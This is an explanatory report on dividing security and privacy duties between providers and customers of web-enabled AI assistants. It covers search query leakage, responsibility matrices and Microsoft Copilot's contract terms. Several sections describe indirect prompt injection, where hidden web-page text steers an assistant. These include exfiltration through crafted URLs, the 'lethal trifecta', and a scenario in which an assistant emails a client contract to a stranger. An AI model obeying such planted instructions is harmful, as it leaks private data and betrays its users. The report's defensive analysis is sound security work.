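# Shared responsibility for AI assistants with web access: dividing duties between provider and customer

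## How AI assistants use the web, and why duties must be divided

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks using a large language model, which produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. On its own, the model can draw only on its training data, which stops at some date, and the text the user supplies. With web access, the assistant can also look up a share price or a new regulation while it works on an answer. Many organisations now give their staff such assistants, including Microsoft 365 Copilot and OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise.

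Several parties are involved when an AI assistant uses the web. The platform provider ("provider") runs and sells the assistant. The customer is the organisation that adopts it, configures it and gives it to staff. A search vendor runs the search engine that the assistant calls, and often has no contract with the customer. Since none of them controls the whole process, someone has to decide who is responsible for which part.

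### One question, step by step

In its Copilot documentation, Microsoft gives the example of an employee who writes that their company is considering acquiring Fabrikam, an invented firm, and asks for a summary of Fabrikam's finances and strategy. The request then goes through roughly the same steps as it would in other providers' assistants.

1. Before the employee types anything, the customer's administrator has already settled whether search is available. Copilot's switch works by user or group, and an administrator who never touches it normally leaves search on. OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu* describes a similar switch.
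2. The model, on the provider's systems, decides whether the question needs the web. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a guide for developers who build on that company's Claude models, lists recent events and current prices among the triggers. The model answers from memory where the facts are stable.
3. The model writes the search query. For the Fabrikam question Copilot produces two, "Fabrikam strategy" and "Fabrikam financials". The word "acquisition" stays behind.
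4. The search vendor runs the query. Copilot uses Microsoft's own search engine, Bing, and ChatGPT may send queries there too. Both providers remove account identifiers first, but Bing operates separately from Microsoft 365 and handles data differently.
5. Results come back, and the assistant may go on to fetch whole pages. The provider's servers usually make the request. The website's owner answers it and controls what the page contains.
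6. The provider's software puts the retrieved text into the model's context window, the stretch of text that the model takes in at one time. The employee's question is already there, perhaps along with internal documents and emails.
7. The model writes an answer with links to its sources, or returns to step 2. Anthropic reckons on one to three searches for a single fact and ten or more for comparative research. An assistant with other tools may also act, for instance by sending an email. The employee decides whether to rely on the result.

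In a finished product like Copilot, the customer acts at the first and last steps. The customer's earlier choices about documents and connected systems also determine what else is in the context window at step 6. The other steps happen on machines belonging to the provider, the search vendor or a website owner.

### Three kinds of web access

How much information a request exposes depends on how the assistant reaches the web. With plain search, the assistant sends a query and gets text back. The search vendor learns the query, but the operators of the websites in the results may learn nothing. OpenAI lets developers restrict its search tool to cached results, so that it fetches no live content.

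When an assistant fetches a chosen page, the site's owner also receives the exact address requested, including anything added to the end. Anthropic warns that publishers may keep those additions even when its own tool qualifies for zero data retention. Fetching also brings in far more outside text. Anthropic estimates that an average web page contains about 2,500 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and a research paper in PDF about 125,000.

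A browsing agent operates a browser much as a person would, clicking buttons and filling in forms. The site receives whatever the agent submits. If the user is signed in to a site, the agent can act through that account, so a mistake may result in an unwanted purchase rather than just a bad answer, as with plain search. *Understanding prompt injections* (OpenAI, 2025) describes precautions for OpenAI's agent. Users can run it logged out, it asks for confirmation before completing a purchase, and on sensitive sites it pauses when the user switches to another tab.

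A list of duties with a single line for "web access" will miss most of the ways assistants use the web. Product settings can also make these uses hard to separate. In ChatGPT, a user who loses web search may also lose the research and browsing agents that depend on it.

### Prompt injection and exfiltration

A language model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text, and prompt injection exploits this. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes two forms. In direct injection, the user types the malicious text. In indirect injection, the assistant retrieves the text from a web page, a document or a tool's output and treats it as a legitimate instruction. Web access exposes the assistant to indirect injection, which can work even when the user has done nothing wrong.

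Google searched an archive of the public web and found a website whose source code contains a harmless instruction, invisible to human visitors, for AI systems to change their conversational tone. An employee who asked an assistant to summarize that site might get a summary in an odd style and never learn why. Google also found businesses that use hidden instructions to make assistants promote them over their competitors.

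Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types a command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers prevent SQL injection by keeping commands and data separate. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models can't be protected this way, because a model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Training and filters can lower the odds that an injected instruction works, but David C thinks they may never bring the odds to zero.

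A web page picked at random poses little danger. Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, analysed 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed 15,300 injected instructions on 11,700 pages, or roughly one address in 100,000. About 70% of the instructions were in parts of the page that a browser does not display. Many were hardly attacks, since some site owners only wanted to protect their content or detect bots. Google also saw little sophistication. However, its count of malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, and its archive leaves out most social media. Assistants also do not read pages at random, so someone who wants to reach a particular company's assistant will put instructions where that company is likely to search.

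Exfiltration is the movement of private data to an outsider, and a web address (URL) can carry that data. OpenAI's *ChatGPT generated links* describes a user who asks where to buy a car. The assistant knows that the user lives in London and offers a link with "London" in it. Clicking the link tells the car site where the user lives, which is probably what the user wants. An attacker would want the URL to contain a document title or an email address instead. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that the attacker can try to make the assistant load such a URL itself, for example as an embedded image. The attacker can then read the data in the site's logs, and the user may see nothing.

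### The lethal trifecta

Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", described the conditions for this kind of theft in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). The assistant must have access to private data, read untrusted content (anything an outsider could have written), and have some way to communicate outward. When all three conditions are present, an attacker's text can lead the assistant to collect the data and send it out.

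Removing an assistant's exposure to untrusted content, its access to sensitive data or its ability to send data out stops this kind of attack, as the Frontier Model Forum shows with an email assistant. A stranger sends a message with hidden instructions to gather sensitive messages from the inbox and forward them. If the assistant processes mail only from trusted senders, the instructions never reach the model. If it can open only part of the inbox, the stranger can steal less, and if it can write only to approved recipients, the stranger gets nothing. These limits work even when the model does not notice the attack, which is their great advantage over a filter that catches most attempts.

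Web access creates two of the three conditions, because the open web is untrusted content and a page request sends a message to the outside. The customer adds the third when it switches on a connector, a link that lets the assistant read another system such as email or a document store. So a provider's feature and a customer's setting can create the dangerous combination even if each looks reasonable alone. In the documentation for its page-fetching tool, Anthropic tells developers to use the tool only in trusted environments or with non-sensitive data, and mentions a "residual risk" even then. That advice is hard to follow when the assistant's main attraction is that it reads the company's files.

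Breaking up the trifecta limits data theft, but attackers can also manipulate what the assistant recommends. In an example from OpenAI, a user asks for help finding an apartment, and hidden text in a listing causes the assistant to recommend that listing regardless of what the user wanted. This attack works even if the assistant has no access to private data and no way to send data out.

### Wrong answers and revealing queries

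Web access can also fail without an attacker. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* warns that search results and citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect, and advises users to open the cited source and check that it supports the answer. Anthropic's fetching tool keeps copies of pages to save time, so the model may work from an older version than a visitor would see. A link under a sentence is easy to mistake for proof, and the customer's employee has to avoid that mistake.

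Search queries can also reveal sensitive information, even if the user's name is removed. Copilot does not send whole documents to Bing, but a query can include words from a document that the employee has open in an app like Word or refers to in the prompt. In one of Microsoft's examples, an employee asks Copilot to summarize an internal strategy paper on clean energy and check whether Fabrikam has announced something similar, and Copilot sends Bing the query "Fabrikam clean energy policy announcements". ChatGPT can also use saved memories when it writes queries, so if a user once mentioned being vegan, the word may appear in a restaurant search.

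In *MosaicLeaks*, Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) tested how much such queries reveal when someone reads them together. They built 1,001 research tasks, most of which mix company documents with web pages, and gave a second model only the assistant's web queries, which a search vendor or network proxy might see. In their example, two queries are about a grocery chain's traffic growth in 2020 and a third, on another subject, contains the figure 15%, which an observer can connect to the traffic growth. With one small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, 34.0% of runs revealed at least part of a private fact.

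That number does not apply to ordinary office use, because the tasks were designed to provoke leaks, the company documents were synthetic, and the observer saw every query. The remedies matter more for dividing duties. Any customer could prompt the models to protect privacy, but doing so had inconsistent effects. Special training cut the leakage to 6.5% and raised accuracy from 48.7% to 58.1%, but only the provider of a finished product, or the maker of its model, can retrain the model.

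### The cloud model, and why the web strains it

When organisations moved from their own machines to rented computing, they divided security duties with their suppliers under the shared responsibility model, in which the provider secures the service and the customer secures its own use of it. Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model* shows how this division changes with the type of service. The last column of the table below extends the model to AI assistants by analogy.

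| Service type | The provider manages | The customer manages | Closest case for an assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure as a service (raw computing) | Buildings, computers, physical network | Operating systems, network controls, applications, data | The customer runs a downloadable model on rented servers and builds its own search tool |
| Platform as a service (a place to build software) | Hardware and operating systems | Applications and data | The customer's developers build an assistant on a provider's model and search tool |
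| Software as a service (a finished product) | Nearly everything else | Data, devices, accounts and identities | Staff use Copilot or ChatGPT Enterprise |

In every row the customer is responsible for its data, devices and accounts. The services differ in how many other choices they give the customer. An administrator of ChatGPT Enterprise can turn search on or off for a role. A developer who builds on OpenAI's platform can also restrict searches to as many as 100 named sites, and one who builds on Anthropic's can cap the number of searches. A customer with more settings has more duties, including finding out which settings exist.

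Web access fits this scheme badly because the scheme has two parties, and a third writes part of the input. Whoever writes a web page has signed no agreement, and neither the provider nor the customer can know in advance who that will be. Yet the page's text enters the context window alongside the employee's. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares the assistant to a customer service agent, who works for an employer but deals all day with outsiders, some of whom will lie to get a refund. Sensible companies cap refunds because they assume that some lies will succeed.

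Email services have always carried strangers' text, and the cloud's division of responsibility still worked for them. A mail server only stores and delivers a phishing message, so the attack succeeds only if a person is deceived. An AI assistant, however, can follow the message's instructions itself. The provider and the customer then both contribute to a single theft, because the provider's model followed the instruction and the customer's connector gave it access to the data.

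The Frontier Model Forum also counts toolmakers, users and even the sites that agents visit among those who share responsibility for security. This seems right as a description of who has influence, but nobody can hold a hostile page author to that responsibility. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) concedes that the company's safeguards are "not a guarantee" and asks customers to think carefully about the tools, data and permissions they grant. The advice is fair, but it leaves open who is responsible when both sides have been careful and an attack still succeeds. The question will remain after the next product update if Gavish (2026) is right, in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, that such attacks are not the kind of problem one solves and moves on from. Any duty the page's author will not carry falls to the provider and the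 customer. Unless they write down how they divide it, each can reasonably assume that the other is responsible.

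## Writing down who is accountable for what

A responsibility matrix is a table that lists each activity and names who is accountable for the outcome, who is responsible for doing the work and who supports it. The accountable and responsible parties can be different. For example, a managing director can be accountable for fire safety without ever testing an alarm. With AI assistants, the two are often different because much of the work happens on the provider's machines, while the customer bears the consequences.

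Several organisations have published models for dividing these duties. A customer can't simply copy one, because the models divide different things and one lists no owners.

### What the published models divide

Microsoft splits an AI system into three layers. The platform layer runs the model, the application layer is the product people use, and the usage layer covers how they use it, including user accounts, acceptable-use rules and training. Web search falls mostly in the application layer, where the software gathers outside text and adds it to the user's question. Microsoft generally assigns security duties to whoever performs the task. This is a sensible start, but it doesn't distinguish performing a task from being accountable for it. It also leaves unclear who is responsible when the provider performs a task according to a setting the customer chose.

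*AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), uses five layers. It keeps the application and platform layers, widens the usage layer to include regulatory compliance, and adds an information layer, which covers data and who may use it, and a model provider layer, which covers training and known weaknesses. Alongside the layers it defines eight roles, including model provider, application developer, data provider and user, and one company can fill several. The closest role for a search vendor is data provider, though CoSAI seems to have meant suppliers of datasets, and no role covers outsiders who write the web pages an assistant reads.

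The Frontier Model Forum starts from actors instead. It names developers, who make the underlying model; deployers, who serve the agent to users; suppliers of tools and of harnesses (the software that surrounds a model and manages its work); third parties, such as the websites an agent visits; and users. It wants each actor's guidance to match the layers that actor directly controls, which is probably the most useful principle in any of these documents. But the list lacks detail that web access requires. The Forum defines toolmakers without giving them any duties, and it suggests only that third parties may be able to detect what an agent has authority to do. "Deployer" is also ambiguous, because Microsoft serves Copilot to a customer's staff but the customer decides which of them get it.

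Anthropic describes an agent as having four parts: the model, the harness (the instructions and guardrails the model works under), the tools, and the environment (the product the agent runs in and the files, websites and systems it can reach). In Anthropic's example of an assistant that files travel expenses, the harness might include a rule to flag anything over a hundred dollars, and without tools the assistant could read a receipt but not submit it. A weakness in any one part can undo careful work on the others.

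A narrower Anthropic document, *Security model*, comes closest to a usable matrix. It covers developers who build agents on Anthropic's platform but run the agents' tools in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, on their own infrastructure. It lists nine responsibilities that fall to these customers, including storing keys safely, deleting logs, and egress control, a technical limit on the outside addresses a system can reach. Without egress control, a compromised tool could contact any machine on the internet. The document also lists four things Anthropic cannot do for the customer, such as inspect the sandbox's software or know that a key has leaked. A customer can act on this list because most items are specific controls with one owner and a stated reason. However, the document is one-sided, covering Anthropic's own duties in a single sentence.

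| Model | What it divides | Does it name owners? | Weak point for web access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Three layers | Yes, by type of service | Unclear where a customer's setting governs the provider's work |
| CoSAI | Five layers, with eight roles | Yes, but sometimes two at once | No role for the authors of web pages |
| Frontier Model Forum | Five kinds of actor | Partly | Few duties for toolmakers and websites |
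| Anthropic, parts of an agent | Four components | No | Leaves the whole division open |
| Anthropic, self-hosted sandbox | Nine customer duties | Yes | Covers only customers who host the sandbox |

### Who owns Anthropic's four components

Some security vendors have inferred who is responsible for each of Anthropic's four components. Pik (2026), in *Anthropic's Shared Responsibility Security Model for AI Agents, Explained*, makes the model provider responsible for the model, and the organisation that deploys the agent responsible for the harness, tools and environment. Pik attributes this split to Anthropic and calls it the core message of the framework. NHIMG, a site that sells security training, assigns customers the same three components.

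Anthropic's text does not assign an owner to any component, and its discussion of defence against prompt injection refers to "choices made by every party involved".

Pik is the chief technology officer of Backslash, which sells software to secure the same three components that Pik makes customers responsible for. That alone doesn't make Pik's reading wrong. The stronger evidence against it is that Anthropic and its users both shape the harness and the tools in Anthropic's own products. In an application like Claude Cowork, Anthropic builds the product that the agent runs in and decides how it asks for approval. Users then adjust it, for instance by setting an action to always run, need approval or stay blocked.

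Pik's table is more accurate for a company that builds its own agent around a bare model. A company that buys a finished assistant would be making a serious mistake by adopting the table, because it would accept responsibility for instructions it may never have seen and filters it cannot adjust. After an incident, the provider could cite the buyer's own responsibility matrix to argue that the buyer was accountable.

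### One accountable party per activity

CoSAI's central rule is that each activity should have exactly one accountable party. Without this rule, according to CoSAI's summary of the framework (2026), an incident is usually followed by the model provider blaming the configuration, the cloud provider pointing to its tenant and the application team citing the limits of the model. All three may be telling the truth. The summary refers to one "responsible" party per component, but the framework's own word, "accountable", is better because several people can work on an activity as long as one of them answers for it.

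The framework breaks its own rule. Its main table applies the five layers to four types of service, from finished products to rented servers, with a customer entry and a provider entry for each of the 20 combinations. The provider's entry is always "provider-managed", which CoSAI defines as the provider owning and operating the layer. In seven combinations the customer's entry is "customer-owned", which means that the customer has full accountability and the provider offers no default controls. For a company that runs its own model on rented servers, the table lists the company as fully accountable for the application layer and the server company as owning and operating that same layer. In 11 more combinations, the customer's entry is "shared".

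A charitable reading is that the two entries describe different parts of one layer, and CoSAI's appendix supports it. For finished products such as Copilot and ChatGPT, the appendix assigns application configuration and business rules to the customer, and application design and safety systems to the provider. These lists are much more useful than the main table. But in the appendix's list of the evidence each layer requires, three of the five layers also have two accountable parties.

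CoSAI also ranks agents by autonomy on a scale from L0 to L5. At L4 and L5, where people only handle exceptions or review results afterwards, the supplier of the agent platform takes on "shared accountability" with the application developer for what the agent does. The rule of naming a single accountable party therefore stops applying where agents have the least supervision and the rule would be most useful. The levels are also hard to apply to web assistants. CoSAI gives search and question answering as its example of L0 and research agents as its example of L5, but an employee may use a single product like ChatGPT for both in one afternoon.

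The rule may fail only because the activities are defined too broadly. Chuvala (2026), in *An Anthropic Mapping for the AI Shared Responsibility Framework*, makes this argument from a consultant's experience of deploying Claude. If an application runs on Cloudflare's network and calls a model that Anthropic hosts, two companies are accountable for the platform layer. Chuvala treats the uptime of the application platform and the availability of the model as separate activities, with one company accountable for each. That works well for outages, because the two services can fail separately and someone can usually find out which one was down.

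It is harder to assign responsibility for prompt injection, but a CoSAI appendix gives a worked example. It divides everything that enters the model into seven types of input and names who is responsible for the state of each under three types of service. The customer is always responsible for the user's question, and the model provider is always responsible for the built-in safety prompts. The system prompt, which holds the assistant's standing instructions, is the application developer's responsibility in a finished product and the customer's otherwise. Of the 21 entries, 20 name a single party. CoSAI marks the other one "Shared", and it covers retrieved documents, the route by which a hostile web page reaches the model, when a customer builds on a provider's platform.

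Even an entry that names only one party can mislead. For a finished product, CoSAI assigns responsibility for retrieved documents to the application developer. Those documents may include the customer's own files, and a provider can hardly be held responsible for a contract that someone on the customer's staff saved in the wrong folder.

Dividing the work into smaller activities solves both problems. The customer can be accountable for which folders the assistant may read, and the provider for training the model to ignore instructions in the text it retrieves. Google Cloud similarly divides patching of the prebuilt software on its agent platform into two activities, each with one owner. Google issues a new version when it finds a vulnerability, and the customer makes sure that its own services use the latest version.

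Splitting therefore makes the rule workable for activities, but I doubt that any amount of it would make the rule work for outcomes. In CoSAI's leading example, an injection attack makes a chatbot expose personal data from a connected database, and four parties are accountable. The model provider is accountable for the model's susceptibility, the platform provider for isolating tenants from one another, the application developer for guardrails and data access, and the deploying organisation for classifying the data. This is a good way to assign repairs. But if all four did what they had promised and the attack was one of the few that get through anyway, no row covers the loss. Splitting the activities further makes this worse, because each new row adds a party who can show that it did its part.

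A matrix therefore needs a separate row for residual risk, the risk that remains after all chosen controls are in place. The person named in that row answers for the decision to run the assistant despite that risk. This doesn't settle who pays, as CoSAI leaves consequences and liability to regulation, contracts and governance policy.

### How to fill in a row

A good row in a responsibility table describes something a person can do or fail to do. "Security" is too vague, but "decide which connectors are on" is specific enough. Answering three questions about each activity identifies who is accountable for it.

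**Who can change the control?** The party that can change a control should normally be accountable for it, because no one else can fix it when it fails. If two parties can each change part of the control, the activity needs splitting. If nobody can fully remove a danger, as with the few injection attacks that get past every filter, the remaining danger belongs in the row for residual risk.

**Who can see it fail?** This is often not the party that can prevent the failure. In the self-hosted arrangement, the customer holds the key that connects its sandbox to Anthropic's service, and only the customer can keep it safe. But Anthropic may notice unusual use of the key before the customer does. The customer should stay accountable for the key, and the supporting column should list the provider as the party that warns. Anthropic says it can detect unusual use but does not promise a warning, so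 a customer that wants one should ask for it in writing.

A party has less motive to prevent a harm that falls on someone else. When an assistant writes a search query that gives away a planned acquisition, the provider controls the wording, but the customer suffers from the leak. Making the customer accountable would be pointless, because it can't rewrite the query. But since the provider has less to lose, the customer needs something to hold the provider to, such as a contract term or a published test result.

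The last step is to write down one accountable party for each duty. On the customer's side, this should be a job title rather than a department, so that a specific person can be asked what went wrong. CoSAI also asks for evidence behind every assignment, such as approved policies, configurations, logs, test results or an outside auditor's certificate. This is good practice for small firms too, although a dated screenshot of the settings page may be enough for some duties.

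Every row in the customer's spreadsheet that names the provider should cite the contract clause or documentation in which the provider accepts the duty, because listing the provider does not make it accountable. If neither exists, the customer should count that control as missing when it judges the remaining risk. A firm with little bargaining power will probably find several such rows.

### Different products, different lines

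Who is accountable for what depends on the product, even when the provider and the model stay the same. According to Microsoft's *Artificial Intelligence overview*, Microsoft is responsible for Copilot's safety systems and for governing its plugins. If a customer builds its own assistant on Microsoft's Azure platform, the customer becomes accountable for the safety systems and for how the plugins are set up. In both cases, the customer sets the usage policy and reviews what the assistant produces.

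A customer may not notice that it has crossed this line. Developers send requests to a model from their own software through an application programming interface (API), and the answers can look just like those of the provider's chatbot. Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* describes an early example from the 2024 US election season. The outlet and its research partners put voting questions to five models through APIs, and experts found many of the answers inaccurate. Meta and Google replied that their consumer chatbots would better reflect their work on accuracy. Anthropic said its election safeguards would reach the Claude chatbot first and that it hoped to improve the API later.

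Proof News then put six of the questions to four consumer chatbots. This time, Meta AI and Google's Gemini gave stock replies that referred voters to other sources, which were not very informative but not wrong. Asked through the API whether a voter could wear a MAGA hat to the polls in Texas, GPT-4 had answered yes. The ChatGPT chatbot correctly described the state's ban on wearing campaign clothing within 100 feet of a polling place.

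Six questions are very few, and the two rounds did not always use the same model, so the interface may not explain the whole difference. The models are also long out of date. For a responsibility matrix, the companies' own explanation matters most. They said that some safeguards were part of the chatbot and did not come with the API. If a customer built on the API and assumed those safeguards were included, nobody would have been responsible for them.

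OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced that their chatbots would direct voters to particular websites, but neither chatbot did so in the retest of the finished products. Anthropic said bugs had delayed the change. A provider's announcement is therefore weak evidence that a safeguard is running, so the customer should test the product and interface that its staff will use.

### A matrix for a firm of 600

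A hypothetical professional services firm has 600 staff, of whom 400 are general staff, 160 handle client files, and 40 are executives or finance staff. The firm buys a ready-made assistant with access to web search, internal documents and email. The firm's administrators can switch search, connectors and email sending on or off for each group. The provider picks the search vendor, and the provider's software writes the queries.

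This assistant meets all three conditions of the lethal trifecta, since it reads private files, takes in text from strangers and can send messages out. The firm might divide the duties like this:

| Duty, stated as an activity | Accountable | Does the work | Supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor choice: approve the provider and the search vendor that comes with it | Chief operating officer | Procurement and IT staff | Provider, by naming its search vendors |
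| Routing: send out only the text a search needs, and only to the named vendors | Provider | Provider | Head of IT, by checking search records where the product offers them |
| Untrusted content: make the assistant resist instructions hidden in pages and emails | Provider | Provider | Staff, by reporting strange answers |
| Tool scoping: decide which tools, connectors and actions are on | Head of IT | IT administrators | Provider, by supplying switches that work |
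| Access groups: keep each person in the right group | Chief operating officer | Human resources and IT administrators | Team managers, by reporting when people change jobs |
| Usage policy: decide what staff may use the assistant for and what data they may enter | Compliance manager | Compliance manager | Team managers and the provider, by explaining the rules and the product's known limits |
| Residual risk: decide whether to run the assistant with the risk that remains | Managing director | Head of IT, by drafting the risk statement | Provider, by disclosing known weaknesses |

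Routing is the row most likely to cause an argument, because the firm can turn search off. Under the method, the head of IT is accountable for that switch, which goes under tool scoping, and the provider is accountable for the wording and destination of the queries. The 40 executives and finance staff have the most to lose, because their questions are the most likely to reveal a deal or a bad quarter. If the provider will not put in writing what leaves its systems, the head of IT has a good reason to keep search off for that group.

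Access groups show why the accountable person and the person doing the work may differ. IT administrators can move anyone into any group within a minute, but they can't tell whether a particular employee still works on client files. Each team's manager knows this, but only for that team. The chief operating officer has authority over all the managers and can require them to report changes.

Each row covers a different question, so nobody can answer for an incident by pointing to someone else's row. Suppose one of the 160 employees asks the assistant to compare a client's contract with the terms on a supplier's website. Hidden text on the site tells the assistant to email the contract to an outside address, and the assistant does it. The provider has to explain why the model obeyed and what it will change. The head of IT has to explain why the assistant could send a client's contract to a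 stranger. If the employee had moved to another job in March and should have lost access to client files then, the chief operating officer has to explain why they still had it.

Everyone may also have kept their promises. The provider's defences performed as well as it had claimed, the employee needed the file, and the firm had allowed outside email because the work depends on it. In that case, the managing director is accountable for deciding to run the assistant on those terms. The head of IT would be a poor choice for this row because they would have to judge whether their own controls are good enough. So would the provider, which can disclose the weaknesses but should not decide how much risk the firm's clients bear. The clients are not in the matrix, even though some of the worst harm would fall on them, which is a good reason to put the most senior person in this row.

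The provider remains accountable for its own two rows even after the managing director signs. The risk statement should make explicit that a firm accepting some risk of injection has not agreed to a filter that nobody maintains.

If the firm's developers later replace the product with their own assistant, built through an API, the firm will need to redo the matrix. The firm's code would then control what goes to the web and supply the system prompt, so the firm would become accountable for most of the routing row. Untrusted content would need two rows, because the provider would still train the model but the firm would become accountable for the safety systems around it. If the firm also hosted the sandbox, it would take on egress control, keys and logs, and need to employ someone who knows how to manage them.

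## Choosing vendors and routing requests to them

In the matrix for the firm of 600, choosing a vendor and routing requests are separate duties with separate owners. The firm still has to consider them together, because the terms that protect a piece of text depend on where the text goes. For example, Microsoft Search in Bing used a single employee query to search the company's intranet and the public web at the same time. Under Microsoft's terms, the copy that searched the intranet was Customer Data, which the company's contract protected, but the identical copy sent to Bing.com was not Customer Data.

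A customer that has approved Microsoft or OpenAI as a vendor has approved only part of what it will use. It also needs to know which services outside the product receive its requests and which terms apply to each.

### The four routing decisions

Someone, or some piece of software, makes four decisions about each request.

1. Whether to search at all. The customer sets the outer limit with a switch, and within that limit the model usually decides case by case. Some products also prefer certain sources. If a ChatGPT user selects connected company sources, OpenAI says that ChatGPT may turn to the web only when those sources cannot answer. A search that never happens reveals nothing, so this is the cheapest place to prevent a leak.
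2. What text to send. The provider's software writes the query from the user's question, and sometimes from a document or an earlier part of the conversation. Few products let anyone at the customer edit it first.
3. Which vendor receives the text. The provider normally chooses, and its choice determines who stores the query, for how long and in which country.
4. Whether to fetch the page live or read a cached copy that someone saved earlier. A live visit shows up in the website's logs. A firm that is quietly studying Fabrikam would probably prefer a week-old copy of Fabrikam's investor page, while a firm checking whether a regulation took effect this morning needs the live one. OpenAI uses cached results in some restricted modes.

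The customer usually controls only the first decision, and only in part.

### How Copilot writes a query

Microsoft publishes examples of the queries that Copilot writes, so readers can check the design against its results. Copilot looks for terms in the prompt where web information would improve the answer and builds a query of a few words. According to Microsoft, it leaves out the user's name and the tenant ID, which identifies the customer, and sends the whole prompt only if the prompt is very short. Microsoft's example of a short prompt is "local weather", but Copilot could also send a short prompt that contains confidential information, such as "Fabrikam takeover price".

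As in the clean energy example, the words in a query can also come from a document. This can happen even with Copilot Chat, a version that cannot search the company's files by itself. Microsoft's *Privacy and protections* explains that Copilot Chat's queries may contain terms from an uploaded file or from a page the employee is viewing in the Edge browser.

In the Fabrikam example, Copilot leaves out the acquisition, which helps a good deal. Still, "Fabrikam strategy" and "Fabrikam financials" together look like the start of due diligence, and anyone who could connect them to a particular competitor might guess that an acquisition is planned. Bing does not receive the sender's identity, so the risk depends on whether the text of this query or another one reveals it.

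In another of Microsoft's examples, an employee asks what decision a coworker made about shipping "our Contoso product". The answer is in the company's own files, and the web has nothing useful on the subject. Copilot searches anyway, sending Bing the coworker's name followed by "decision about shipping Contoso product". This gives Bing an employee's name, a product name and the subject of an internal decision. Removing the tenant ID doesn't help much when the query itself names the product. Yet Copilot sends no query when an employee asks for a document that a coworker wrote last week, which is also an internal question.

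In *Microsoft 365 Copilot Web Search*, a post on Microsoft's blog, Parekh (2025) puts prompts about mergers and acquisitions in a "needs care" category and advises customers to keep non-public details out of them. An employee can often do this. For example, "Summarize Fabrikam's finances and strategy" would probably produce the same two queries without mentioning a deal. But the software should be doing this job, because the employee does not write the query and sees it only after Copilot has sent it. The provider should therefore remain accountable for the query's wording.

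### Stopping a sensitive search

Microsoft (2026) has since added a control that can stop a web search before Copilot sends any text out. The control is part of data loss prevention (DLP), a set of tools that look for sensitive information and restrict what happens to it. Customers select types of information, such as credit card or passport numbers, or define their own. If a prompt contains one of the selected types, Copilot does not search the web for that prompt, but it can still answer from internal data if the customer's licence allows it.

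The control does nothing until an administrator creates or changes a policy. *Stop Copilot Web Searches from Leaking Sensitive Data* (Bertram, 2026) describes two ways to get the policy wrong. A rule copied from elsewhere may block the whole prompt instead of only the web search, which leaves employees without any answer. Microsoft's default Copilot policy also starts in simulation mode, which logs matches but blocks nothing. Bertram recommends testing the rule with one prompt that should trigger it and one that should not.

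Even a working rule is better at catching card numbers than planned acquisitions, because card numbers have a recognisable format. The firm could define the names of its acquisition targets as a sensitive type, but someone would then have to keep a list of its most confidential deals in an administration tool. Another limitation is that the rule checks the prompt, while some of the words in a query may come from a document. For documents, Parekh recommends sensitivity labels, which a DLP policy can use to keep Copilot from processing a file at all, but this works only if someone has labelled the file.

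### Different terms for the prompt and the query

European data protection law distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles the data on a controller's behalf. Microsoft is a processor for what the employee types and a controller for the query that Copilot makes from it.

The table below refers to three sets of rules. The Data Protection Addendum (DPA) is Microsoft's standard contract on handling customers' data. The EU Data Boundary is Microsoft's commitment to keep European customers' data in the region. HIPAA is the US law that protects patients' health information.

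| | Prompt and answer | Query sent to Bing |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's role | Processor | Controller |
| Main terms | DPA and Product Terms | Microsoft Services Agreement and Privacy Statement, with extra commitments in the Product Terms |
| DPA | Applies | Does not apply |
| EU Data Boundary | Applies, but model processing may leave the region at busy times | Does not apply |
| HIPAA | Microsoft supports compliance if the customer configures Copilot properly | Does not apply |

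The right-hand column still contains real protection. In the Product Terms, Microsoft promises to treat queries as the customer's confidential information and to use them only as needed to provide the service. It also promises not to use them to train generative foundation models, improve Bing or build advertising profiles. This is probably enough for a firm whose staff mostly look up public facts.

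The customer loses control, because a processor has to follow the customer's instructions about personal data, while a controller makes its own decisions within the law and its promises. The Microsoft Services Agreement is also between Microsoft and each user, so an employee who has never negotiated anything is a party to the terms for the query. The Product Terms take priority where the two conflict.

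Hospitals have the most obvious problem. In a comment under Parekh's post, a reader from a large healthcare organisation objected that the prompt may stay inside Microsoft 365, but its "essence" goes to Bing. HIPAA lets suppliers handle patient information under a business associate agreement, so the reader overstated the law in arguing that such information must never leave the organisation's environment. But the objection holds for web search, because Microsoft states that neither this agreement nor the DPA covers queries. Removing identifiers hides the doctor who asked, but the query may still describe the patient.

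European customers should also check the left-hand column. Jain (2026), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flex Routing*, warned that from 17 April 2026 Microsoft would by default let Copilot's model process European customers' requests outside the EU Data Boundary during peak demand. The possible locations include the United States, Canada and Australia, according to schneider.im's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flex Routing*, and the change applied even to customers whose stored data remained in the EU. Customers who knew about the change could turn it off.

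### What has changed since June 2026

The division in the table comes from Microsoft's documentation as of June 2026, and later documents support it. A support page from August repeats that the Services Agreement and Privacy Statement govern queries, and Microsoft again gives the Product Terms priority. In November, Microsoft's *Privacy & Security Terms*, which are part of the contract, still excluded "any use of Bing within a Product" from the DPA. Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* (2026) has no entry up to 15 November that brings Copilot's queries under the DPA.

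In July, Microsoft (2026) gave Copilot Chat users their own switch for web search, which only users of the full Copilot had before. The administrator's policy still overrides the switch.

The documentation had already changed before June. In March 2025, the same Microsoft page excluded Bing from the DPA but did not mention the controller role, HIPAA or the EU Data Boundary. The legal position may have been the same then, but a customer that relied on this page for its assessment in early 2025 and never returned to it would be missing three facts that could change the result.

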